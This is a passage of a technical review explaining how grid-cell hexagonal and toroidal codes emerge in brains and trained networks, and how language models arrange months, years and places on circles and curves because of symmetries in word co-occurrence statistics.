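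On a track shaped like a wagon wheel, the lattices of individual cells became distorted, but the torus remained. It also appeared while the rats slept, in five of the six modules during REM sleep and in four during slow-wave sleep. *Uncovering 2-D toroidal representations in grid cell ensemble activity during 1-D behavior* reports a torus in mice that ran on a wheel with their heads fixed.

Any module of shifted copies would produce a torus, even if its lattice were square, so the evidence for hexagons is that the two loops run at 60 degrees to each other. The sleep recordings reveal more about the cause, because they suggest that connections within the network maintain the torus. Continuous attractor networks, whose connections researchers set by hand, had predicted this. In these models, the connection between two neurons depends only on their separation on an imaginary sheet, so the connections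 commute with shifts along the sheet and amplify particular waves. However, *The role of oscillations in grid cells' toroidal topology* (di Sarra, Jha and Roudi, 2025) found that neural oscillations play a key part in making the torus appear in such data, so its appearance does not depend on the lattices alone.

### Training networks to path-integrate

The attractor models show how a circuit could produce grids, but not why a brain would have such a circuit. Cueva and Wei (2018), in *Emergence of grid-like representations by training recurrent neural networks*, tried to answer this by training recurrent networks to report a simulated animal's position from its velocity at each step. Some units developed grid-like patterns, while others responded near borders or in bands across the room. But the lattices were square in square rooms, unlike those of real grid cells.

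In the same year, Banino and colleagues published *Vector-based navigation using grid-like representations in artificial agents* in *Nature*. They trained a larger network to predict the activity of simulated place cells and reported hexagonal patterns in one of its layers. Sorscher and colleagues later found that the units with these patterns scored no higher for hexagonal symmetry than smoothed random noise. The network also lost track of position when a wall of the training room was removed and the simulated animal walked past where it had been.

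Sorscher and colleagues obtained much more regular hexagons from a simple recurrent network, in work first presented in 2019. The network's hidden units could not have negative activity. Each output unit was trained to match a place cell with a surround, so its target activity was high at the centre of its field and low in a ring around it. A penalty on large weights helped the network track position outside the training room. The trained network also contained a torus of stable activity patterns, although nobody had built one in. Like the entorhinal cortex, it had many irregular units alongside the regular grid units.

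### How place-cell targets select hexagons

Sorscher and colleagues explain the hexagons by analyzing the target activity that the output units are trained to reproduce. Let $P$ be the matrix of every place cell's target activity at every position. The matrix $\Sigma=PP^{\top}$ gives the similarity of the targets at any two positions. If the place cells cover the room evenly and have fields of the same shape, this similarity depends only on the displacement between the positions. $\Sigma$ therefore commutes with shifts, apart from effects of the walls, and its eigenvectors are plane waves. To reproduce the targets as accurately as possible, the hidden units should use the waves with the largest eigenvalues.

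The shape of the targets determines which waves these are. Suppose each target is a Gaussian of width $\sigma$ minus another that is twice as wide but has the same volume. At spatial frequency $k$, its Fourier transform is proportional to

$$e^{-\sigma^2k^2/2}-e^{-2\sigma^2k^2},$$

and the eigenvalue is proportional to the square of this. The expression is zero at $k=0$ and peaks at about $0.96/\sigma$. Waves in every direction with this frequency do equally well, so the best frequencies form a ring. A hexagonal grid made from them has a spacing of about $7.5\,\sigma$. With a plain Gaussian target, the peak lies at $k=0$, and the best pattern is uniform activity.

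Shift symmetry thus gives the plane waves, and the surround sets their frequency, but neither determines how the waves on the ring combine. Without a further constraint, networks learned irregular mixtures. When the ring was small compared with the room, only a few waves along the walls fitted, and the networks learned square grids, which may explain Cueva and Wei's result.

Requiring activity to be nonnegative favours hexagons. Every sum of waves dips below zero, so it needs an added constant, which uses up activity without carrying information about position. The constants needed for waves of amplitude 1 are as follows.

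| Waves on the ring | Constant needed | Share of mean squared activity that varies with position |
|---|---|---|
| One | 1 | 33% |
| Two, perpendicular | 2 | 20% |
| Three, with frequencies adding up to zero | 1.5 | 40% |

Three waves at 60 degrees need a smaller added constant to keep their sum from going negative than two perpendicular waves do, because the three never all reach $-1$ at the same place. Sorscher and colleagues prove that a penalty on negative activity favours such triples.

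This explanation relies on data symmetry, with the targets as the data, and not on learner invariance or path integration. Sorscher and colleagues found that a feedforward network that received no velocity input and did no path integration also learned hexagons under the same conditions.

### Movement as a matrix

A second group of theories does start from movement. *Learning Grid Cells as Vector Representation of Self-Position* (2018), by Gao and colleagues, represents the animal's position as a vector and its movement as a matrix that acts on this vector. Dorrell, Latham and colleagues (2022), in *Actionable Neural Representations*, develop the mathematical consequences. Let $g(x)$ be the activity of all the neurons at position $x$. They require that every step $d$ have its own matrix $T(d)$, which works at all positions:

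$$g(x+d)=T(d)\,g(x).$$

Two steps in a row must have the same effect as the single combined step, so the matrices form a representation of the group of shifts on the activity patterns the code uses. This representation splits into blocks that each rotate a cosine and a sine of one frequency. Each neuron's activity must therefore be a constant plus a sum of plane waves. Each frequency takes two dimensions, so a code with $N$ neurons must have fewer than $N/2$ frequencies.

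This is equivariance with a linear action, and many different codes satisfy it. Place cells evenly spaced on a ring also satisfy the equation, because a step moves the activity from one cell to another. Such a code uses as many frequencies as the number of cells allows, so the requirement restricts the features much more when there are few neurons. Even then, random mixtures of a few waves satisfy it, so the hexagons must come from further conditions.

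Gao, Xu and colleagues add conformal isometry. This means that a small step changes the activity vector by an amount proportional to the length of the step, whatever its direction. *Emergence of Grid-like Representations by Training Recurrent Networks with Conformal Normalization* (2023) builds the condition into recurrent networks and reports hexagonal patterns. A short calculation suggests why. If a module covers all shifts evenly, the squared change in activity for a step $d$ is proportional to

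$$\sum_j\bigl(1-\cos(k_j\cdot d)\bigr)\approx\sum_j\Bigl(\tfrac12(k_j\cdot d)^2-\tfrac1{24}(k_j\cdot d)^4\Bigr).$$

The quadratic part is the same in every direction for both two perpendicular waves and three waves at 60 degrees. The next part is the same in every direction only for the three waves, so hexagons preserve distances equally in all directions over longer steps. This condition does not produce several grid spacings. According to Dorrell and Whittington, the models of this kind with multiple modules have them because the researchers divided the neurons into modules beforehand.

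Dorrell and colleagues instead add three conditions: nonnegative activity, a limit on each neuron's average squared activity, and a code that keeps positions distinct. They express the last as a loss to minimize:

$$\mathcal L=\iint e^{-\|g(x)-g(x')\|^2/2\sigma^2}\,\chi(x,x')\,p(x)\,p(x')\,dx\,dx'.$$

The exponential is large when two positions have similar codes, and $\sigma$ is now a distance between activity vectors. The factor $p$ describes how often the animal visits each position, and $\chi$ gives little weight to pairs of positions that are close together.

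A neuron needs a lattice of related frequencies to be nonnegative with a small constant. The population can contain only a limited number of frequencies, so the neurons share them. Shifted copies of one pattern use the same frequencies, so the neurons form a module. The factor $\chi$ favours low frequencies and $p$ favours high ones, so the best frequencies lie in a ring-shaped band, and a hexagonal lattice fits the most frequencies into it.

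The exponential in the loss leads to several grid spacings. Once the codes for two positions are more than about $\sigma$ apart, separating them further barely helps, so the code improves most by separating positions whose codes are still similar. Two modules whose frequencies have a simple ratio such as 3:2 return to the same joint state after a short distance, which gives different positions the same code. Frequencies with less simple ratios leave fewer positions with similar codes. In simulations, minimizing the loss produced several modules of roughly hexagonal cells.

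The theory also predicts that modules should differ in orientation, typically by about four degrees, which agrees with a preliminary comparison with rat data. It fails in three dimensions. There it predicts a regular arrangement of firing fields, but recordings from animals moving through a volume show irregular ones. Dorrell and colleagues suggest that navigation in three dimensions may be suboptimal. The theory could equally be missing something about how the entorhinal cortex develops or what it does.

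### Thousands of networks without grid cells

*No Free Lunch from Deep Learning in Neuroscience* (Schaeffer, Khona and Fiete, 2022) is the main challenge to the claim that path integration by itself leads networks to develop grid cells. The researchers trained more than 11,000 networks to path-integrate, varying the architecture, activation function, training method and output targets. Most networks located the simulated animal to within 10 centimetres, but few contained anything like a grid cell. This was so even though a network needed only one unit with a high enough score for hexagonal symmetry to count, and the search concentrated on settings close to those that had produced grids before.

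Grid cells appeared when the network's target was a difference of softmaxes, but not when it had to report coordinates or imitate place cells with plain Gaussian fields. A difference of softmaxes subtracts a wide bump from a narrow one after scaling each so that its values add up to 1 across the place cells. The papers by Sorscher and colleagues described a difference of two Gaussians of equal height, but their code used the softmax version. When Schaeffer and colleagues trained networks on the equal-height version, they got no grid cells.

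This detail matters because it changes the Fourier transform. The softmax version corresponds to two Gaussians of equal volume. If they instead have equal heights and one is twice as wide, the wide one has four times the volume. The eigenvalue at $k=0$ is then about a hundred times that of the best wave with $k$ near $1.4/\sigma$, so uniform activity dominates.

Even suitable difference-of-Gaussians targets rarely produced grids. In a dense search of the region where the theory allows grids, only one of 1,086 runs scored better than the softmax networks, and two more runs with the same settings but different random seeds scored poorly. The networks that learned grids almost always had a single module, whose spacing grew with the width of the targets. The researchers therefore set the spacing through their choice of target width, so it was not a prediction about the brain.

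Schaeffer and colleagues also made the targets more like real place cells by giving them several fields of different sizes. The networks located the animal as accurately as before, but the grids disappeared. The researchers attribute this to the targets' loss of shift symmetry. The variety of field sizes may matter as much, because it mixes many preferred frequencies and blurs the ring even if the fields remain evenly spread on average.

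These experiments come close to what the causal claim requires, because changing the targets while keeping the task the same changes the features. They show that neither path integration nor nonnegative activity is enough to produce grid cells, and they support Sorscher and colleagues' own account of the role of the targets.

### The dispute from 2022 to 2026

Sorscher and colleagues replied in November 2022 with *When and why grid cells appear or not in trained path integrators*, which argued that hexagonal grids robustly appear exactly when their theory predicts them. On this view, thousands of networks without grids are to be expected, because most had unsuitable training targets.

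Schaeffer and colleagues answered that this concedes the main point. *Disentangling Fact from Grid Cell Fiction in Trained Deep Path Integrators* (2023) calls the unified theory a theory of the targets' Fourier structure, not of path integration. The objection is partly about presentation. The highlights of the 2023 paper on the unified theory state that "RNNs trained to path integrate with nonnegative firing develop hexagonal grid cells", without mentioning the targets, but the short summary on the same page says that outputs with a surround are essential.

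The two sides also disagree about the experiments. Sorscher and colleagues had released code in which plain Gaussian targets produced square lattices. Schaeffer and colleagues found that the lattices depended on a particular learning rate and training method, and on randomly silencing half the units in one layer during training. Changing these settings removed the lattices without harming path integration. The two sides also tested different widths for the softmax target. The reply showed stable grids at widths from 11 to 13 centimetres, while Schaeffer and colleagues tested widths from 8 to 20 centimetres and found that grids often disappeared, even in networks as large as those in the reply.

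A model that is sensitive to its settings could still be right, since evolution could have found the ones that work. A more serious problem is that the theory needs targets with an inhibitory surround, which real place cells do not have. In *Testing Assumptions Underlying a Unified Theory for the Origin of Grid Cells* (2023), Schaeffer, Khona and colleagues conclude that biological grid cells probably have a different origin from those in trained networks.

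They kept trying to derive grid cells from training. In *Self-supervised learning of representations for space generates multi-modular grid cells* (2023), Schaeffer and colleagues trained a network whose recurrent weights depend on the animal's velocity. As Dorrell and Whittington describe it, the objective combined a version of Dorrell and colleagues' separation loss with conformal isometry and a term that limits the network's capacity. Activity was nonnegative and had a fixed total length. The network developed several grid-cell modules with aligned axes. The researchers still had to choose these conditions, but they could justify each as a property of a good position code without referring to the shape of grid cells.

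By 2026, Dorrell and Whittington saw broad agreement that grid cells are an efficient code for position that also permits path integration under biological limits. Whittington and Dorrell both worked on one of the theories they favour, but their comparison of models helps to separate the ingredients. When neurons are plentiful, place cells are the best code in every case they consider. When neurons are scarce, the result depends on two choices:

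| | Objective keeps rewarding separation of distinct positions | Objective rewards separating confused positions |
|---|---|---|
| No path integration | place cells with one field | place cells with several irregular fields |
| Path integration | one grid module | several grid modules |

Models that only encode position can produce hexagons, but their cells' axes fall into two groups 30 degrees apart, which does not happen in real modules. Adding path integration to the same objectives aligns the axes. Rotating the lattices relative to one another would make the code more efficient, because cells with identical lattices all fail to distinguish the same positions. But shifted copies of one lattice are ideal for updating the code after a step. If one cell is active and the animal steps north, the next cell to fire is the one whose lattice lies one step further north, wherever the animal is.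 The need for equivariance therefore explains a module's shared lattice better than it explains the hexagons.

*The Principle of Isomorphism* (2025) obtains hexagonal patterns by assuming that the population's activity lies on a torus and adding conformal isometry. When the model was coupled to a path-integrating network, it no longer needed a separate constraint on the size of the torus. *Shared Spatial Memory Through Predictive Coding* (2025) reports hexagonal patterns in a recurrent network trained to predict its own future sensory input.

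The hand-built attractor models update position the way the brain seems to, but none of the trained or optimized models in Dorrell and Whittington's review does. In ordinary recurrent networks trained on place-cell targets, units with band-like fields perform path integration, and the network can keep track of position without its grid units. The grid units appear to form from the bands because training on those targets favors them. In the brain, conjunctive cells seem to perform path integration. Their connections, as estimated from spike timing, match those in the attractor models, where each conjunctive cell receives signals from grid cells with the same lattice and excites cells whose lattices are shifted in its preferred direction.

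## Months, years and places in language models

Language models train on text rather than images or movements, but they also arrange some concepts on circles and smooth curves. A large language model is a transformer trained to predict the next token, which is a word or part of a word. Each layer computes a vector of activations for every token. In several models, the vectors for the twelve months lie roughly on a circle, in calendar order. The best-developed explanation is that this comes from a symmetry in the text, and it does not require the model to be invariant to anything.

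### Circles, curves and maps

In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) searched for such shapes automatically. They used sparse autoencoders, which, like sparse coding, describe each activation vector as a sum of a few vectors from a large dictionary. They grouped dictionary vectors that pointed in similar directions and plotted the activations that each group could reconstruct. Weekdays and months appeared in order around circles in both the small version of GPT-2 and Mistral 7B, as did the years of the twentieth century in GPT-2.

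Engels and colleagues then gave the models problems such as "Two days from Monday is". Mistral 7B solved 31 of 49 weekday problems and 125 of 144 month problems, and Llama 3 8B solved 29 and 143. To test whether the models use the circles, they moved the starting day or month to another position on its circle and replaced the rest of the activation vector with its average. In early layers, this changed the answer almost as much as replacing the whole vector did. These models therefore read the starting day or month from the circle, although the experiment does not show how they add. GPT-2 has the circles too, but it solved only 8 weekday problems and 10 month problems, so its circles probably did not form because they help with this arithmetic.

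In three dimensions, the years look less like a circle. *The Origins of Representation Manifolds in Large Language Models* (Modell, Rubin-Delanchy and Whiteley, 2025) reports that in GPT-2 they lie on an open curve that bends several times. *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar rippled curve in Claude 3.5 Haiku. This curve represents the number of characters in a line of text, and the model uses it to determine when to start a new line.

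Language models represent places in something like a map. In *Language Models Represent Space and Time* (2023), Gurnee and Tegmark fitted weighted sums of Llama-2 models' activations that approximately recovered the latitude and longitude of places and the dates of events.

### From word counts to waves

*Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* (Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues, 2026) explains all these shapes by how often words occur near each other. Its theory starts with word embeddings, a simpler technique that gives each word one fixed vector. Methods such as word2vec learn these vectors only from counts of word pairs.

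Let $P_{ij}$ be the probability of finding the words $i$ and $j$ as a nearby pair, and $P_i$ the overall probability of word $i$. The normalized co-occurrence is

$$M_{ij}=\frac{P_{ij}-P_iP_j}{\frac12(P_{ij}+P_iP_j)}.$$

The matrix entry for two words is zero if they occur together as often as chance predicts, and positive if they occur together more often. Earlier work showed that training word embeddings approximately amounts to finding the eigenvectors of this matrix. Each eigenvector gives every word one coordinate, scaled by the square root of the absolute value of its eigenvalue.

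Karkada and colleagues assume that the co-occurrence of two months depends only on the interval between them, so January and March co-occur as much as June and August. The months' part of the matrix $M$ is then circulant, so its eigenvectors are sinusoids. If the embeddings have enough dimensions and $M$ has no negative eigenvalues, the dot product of two word vectors equals their entry in $M$, so this part of the matrix determines how the months' vectors are arranged.

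Their Proposition 1 gives the coordinates. Let the year run from $x=-1$ to $x=1$, and let $x_i$ be the position of word $i$ among $n$ evenly spaced words. Apart from the order and orientation of the axes, the principal components of word $i$ are

$$\sqrt{\tfrac2n}\,\bigl(\sqrt{\lambda_1}\cos\pi x_i,\ \sqrt{\lambda_1}\sin\pi x_i,\ \sqrt{\lambda_2}\cos2\pi x_i,\ \sqrt{\lambda_2}\sin2\pi x_i,\dots\bigr),$$

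where $\lambda_k$ is the Fourier coefficient of the co-occurrence function at $k$ cycles per year. The general version covers periodic grids in any number of dimensions.

As a small example, suppose the normalized co-occurrence of the four seasons is 1 for a season with itself, 0.5 for neighbouring seasons and 0 for opposite ones. This matrix is half the one used for the four-pixel ring, so its one-cycle waves have eigenvalue 1. Subtracting the average vector puts winter, spring, summer and autumn at $(0.71,0)$, $(0,0.71)$, $(-0.71,0)$ and $(0,-0.71)$, evenly spaced on a circle.

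For real months, the size of each wave depends on how quickly co-occurrence falls with the interval. In Wikipedia the fall is roughly exponential, like $e^{-|\Delta x|/\sigma}$, with extra terms because an interval can also run through the new year. Corollary 2 gives the amplitude of the $k$-th pair of waves, in the limit of many evenly spaced words, as

$$a_k=\sqrt{\frac{2\sigma}{1+\sigma^2\pi^2k^2}}.$$

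The variance is proportional to $a_k^2$. If $\sigma=1$, which is half a year, the first pair has about 3.7 times as much variance as the second, a ratio of $(1+4\pi^2)/(1+\pi^2)$. The exact formula for twelve points gives 3.5, and the first pair accounts for about 61% of the total. A plot of the first two components therefore shows a circle.

The second pair bends this circle out of its plane. Because $\cos2\theta=\cos^2\theta-\sin^2\theta$, the third component rises at two opposite sides of the circle and falls at the other two. Karkada and colleagues point out that this produces the Pringle-shaped saddle that earlier researchers saw in three-dimensional plots of the months.

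### Timelines and maps

Years do not wrap round, so their matrix is not circulant. It still depends only on the interval, but the first and last years have neighbours on one side only. For the exponential function, Karkada and colleagues could nevertheless solve the problem exactly in the limit of many years. Applying the operator $1-\sigma^2\,d^2/dx^2$ to $e^{-|x-y|/\sigma}$ gives zero everywhere except at $x=y$. This turns the eigenvector equation into

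$$\phi''=-k^2\phi,$$

apart from a constant that comes from subtracting the mean. The solutions are sinusoids again, and their amplitudes follow the same formula with $k$ in place of $\pi k$. But the ends now determine the frequencies. The sine waves, for example, must satisfy $\tan k=-\sigma k$.

With $\sigma=1$, the first three waves complete about 0.65, 1.05 and 1.56 cycles over the whole period, with variances in the ratio 4.9 to 2.1 to 1. No two of them form a sine and cosine of the same frequency, so the first two components trace a horseshoe instead of a circle, and the faster waves add the ripples.

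This also explains why a linear map can recover dates. The first wave completes less than one cycle, so it rises across most of the period. For $\sigma=1$, it accounts for 95% of the variance in the years' positions, and the other sine waves account for the rest. Karkada and colleagues prove more generally that, for evenly spaced, periodic grids in $D$ dimensions, the squared error from using the first $r$ components falls at least as fast as $r^{-1/D}$. Halving this bound takes about twice as many components for a timeline and four times as many for a map. Because a few slow waves can produce a successful linear readout, it is weaker evidence of a dedicated "year" or "latitude" feature than it may seem.

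### Tests on Wikipedia and Gemma

Karkada and colleagues counted how often pairs of the 25,000 most frequent words appeared within 16 words of each other in 2.72 billion words of English Wikipedia. They gave closer pairs more weight. The co-occurrence of two months depended mostly on how far apart they fall in the year, and it followed the exponential closely except when a month was paired with itself. That exception adds the same amount to every eigenvalue and leaves the waves unchanged. The co-occurrence of years, minus a constant, also followed an exponential.

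Embeddings trained on these counts formed the predicted circle for months and the predicted curve for years. The theory predicted the frequencies and relative amplitudes correctly, but usually not the absolute scale. One reason is that the real matrix has about as many negative eigenvalues as positive ones, which violates an assumption of the simplest version of the theory. Karkada and colleagues relax that assumption in an appendix by using the eigenvalues' absolute values.

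Some months and years deviate from these patterns. The researchers left May out when they computed the principal components, because "may" is also a verb and its vector lies off the circle. The curve for years has kinks at the two world wars, about which Wikipedia has unusually many articles. The symmetry fails there because those years are not interchangeable with others.

The same shapes appeared in Gemma 2 2B, a language model from Google. When the researchers entered month names alone, May was again out of place. With the prompt "The month of the year is May", the distortion faded in later layers as the model used the context. Other features of the input also affected the vectors. Gemma reads years digit by digit, so 1735 and 1835 have similar vectors although they are a century apart.

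For the 48 contiguous US states, the researchers assumed that co-occurrence falls exponentially with distance. They computed the eigenvectors numerically because the states do not form a regular grid. The eigenvectors were slow waves across the map and resembled the components of word embeddings, Gemma and a related text-embedding model. This comparison is only qualitative. The researchers chose the two parameters by eye, and for Gemma they omitted the first component because it reflected whether a state's name had two tokens.

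### Removing the months' co-occurrences

If the circle came only from the months' co-occurrences with each other, deleting these should destroy it. The paper's abstract describes this test as "removing all sentences in which two months co-occur", but in the experiment Karkada and colleagues edited the matrix instead of the text. They set every entry for a pair of months to zero, the value expected by chance. This is cleaner because deleting sentences would also change how often the months occur with other words.

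With 1,000-dimensional embeddings, the months still formed a circle in the correct order, and their dot products closely matched the deleted entries. The information must have come from other words. For example, "ski" occurs more often with December than with August, while "beach" occurs more often with August.

To explain this, Karkada and colleagues assume that each seasonal word $i$ has a time of year $t_i$ when it is most common, and that its probability at time $t$ is

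$$P(i\mid t)=P(i)\,\bigl(1+g(t-t_i)\bigr),$$

where $g$ has its peak at zero and averages to zero over the year. If words occur independently once the season is known, the co-occurrence of any two seasonal words depends only on $t_i-t_j$. The symmetry then covers the whole seasonal vocabulary, and the eigenvalues of the waves grow in proportion to the number of words.

Suppose there are 1,000 seasonal words, including the months, spread evenly over the year, and the normalized co-occurrence of two words is 0.1 times the cosine of the angle between their dates. The one-cycle waves then have eigenvalue $0.1\times1000/2=50$. The block of co-occurrences between months has an eigenvalue of $0.1\times12/2=0.6$, so setting that block to zero changes the 50 by at most 0.6. Embeddings that keep only the largest eigenvectors therefore still place the months on nearly the same circle. Embeddings with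 as many dimensions as words could also reproduce the zeros.

Smaller experiments support this explanation. Ten strongly seasonal words were enough for the embeddings to recover the order of the twelve months without any entries for pairs of months, but the number words from "one" to "seventeen" were not. The error shrank roughly in proportion to one over the square root of the number of seasonal words.

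### Data symmetry without invariance

The waves arise as they do in principal component analysis of shift-symmetric images and in Sorscher and colleagues' account of place-cell targets. The invariance theorem of Marchetti and colleagues does not explain these circles, because a language model's output has to change when the month does. For example, "In January" and "In July" should lead to different predictions about the weather. Unlike modular addition, predicting text does not impose a group structure.

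Because word embeddings learn only from pairwise counts, their waves cover the whole year, like the waves in Ingrosso and Goldt's networks trained on Gaussian images, instead of forming local patches. A transformer can learn much more than pairwise counts. Karkada and colleagues cite evidence that language models learn simple correlations before more complicated ones, which makes it plausible that the early geometry persists. But they prove their results only for word embeddings. For Gemma, they compared shapes and did not retrain the model on text with altered statistics, so the causal evidence is stronger for word embeddings than for large language models.

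Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026), in *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, show that whether a symmetry in the data appears in the features also depends on the learner's capacity and training objective. They trained autoencoders to compress and reconstruct lists of which of 10,000 words occur in a passage of Wikipedia. When capacity was limited, words that occur together received overlapping vectors, so that "December" helped to reconstruct "Christmas", and the months formed a circle. With more capacity, the months' vectors became perpendicular and the circle disappeared, although the text statistics were the same. Roman numerals kept their ordered arrangement for longer as capacity increased. Weight decay favoured overlapping vectors because they need smaller weights.

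### Distances and the space between weekdays

Modell and colleagues offer a complementary theory that does not use groups. They treat a concept as a set of values with distances between them, such as the number of days between two dates. If the cosine similarity of two nearby vectors is a smooth, decreasing function of the squared distance between their values, then lengths along the curve of vectors are proportional to distances in the concept. Their theory describes how the geometry relates to meaning, while Karkada and colleagues explain where the similarities come from.

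The years in GPT-2 do not fit exact shift symmetry. Modell and colleagues found that distances along the curve had a correlation of 0.99 with differences in $\log(2019-\text{year})$, and did not match ordinary time differences. On this scale, 1990 and 1999 are 4.7 times as far apart as 1900 and 1909. Recent years are therefore not interchangeable with earlier ones, perhaps because people write about the recent past in more detail.

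The two theories also differ for very short intervals. With an exponential co-occurrence function, the squared distance between two vectors is at first proportional to the interval. Doubling the number of dates on the same timeline would therefore make the path through them about 1.4 times as long, whereas the theory of Modell and colleagues requires its length to stay the same. Dropping the fastest waves removes the conflict, and Modell and colleagues indeed had to keep only the first few principal components of their text embeddings before the distances fitted.

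When a smooth curve passes through the vectors for a set of words, the points between those vectors need not represent anything. Engels and colleagues had suggested that the weekday circle represents time continuously, because "very early on Tuesday" moved Mistral's vector towards Monday. Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim tested this idea in *Spokes, not a Ring* (2026), mainly in Llama 3.1 8B. Clock times moved the vectors by at most 6.3 degrees, while neighbouring days were 44 to 60 degrees apart. Phrases such as "very rainy" moved the vectors about as far as clock times did. Shifting the vector halfway to the next day changed the model's predicted hour by less than 0.02 hours. An equally large shift in a direction outside the circle, taken from the difference between late and early times, changed the prediction by one to two hours.

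When Gupta and colleagues moved the vector around the circle in an early layer, the model's output changed little near each weekday and rapidly in between. They conclude that the model has seven separate states arranged in a circle. This is compatible with the co-occurrence theory, which predicts where the seven words lie but not that anything lies between them. But it means that the harmonics describe the arrangement of the words better than they describe a continuous variable inside the model.

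### Circles that come from the task

Prieto and colleagues also trained networks on two tasks in which the inputs had no useful correlations, because each pair of inputs occurred only once. One was modular addition, where the network developed circles like those Nanda and colleagues found. The other was to give the direction from one US city to another, using 1,000 cities. This network developed a map, from which a linear readout predicted the coordinates of held-out cities with an $R^2$ of 0.98. Accuracy on the task was 93% when only the directions in its representation that encode the coordinates were kept, and 22% when they were removed.

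Similar circles and maps can therefore come from the statistics of the data or from a computation that needs them. In GPT-2, the statistics are the more likely source, because the model can barely do calendar arithmetic. Mistral and Llama use the circles for this arithmetic, and training on it may have strengthened circles that word statistics had already produced.
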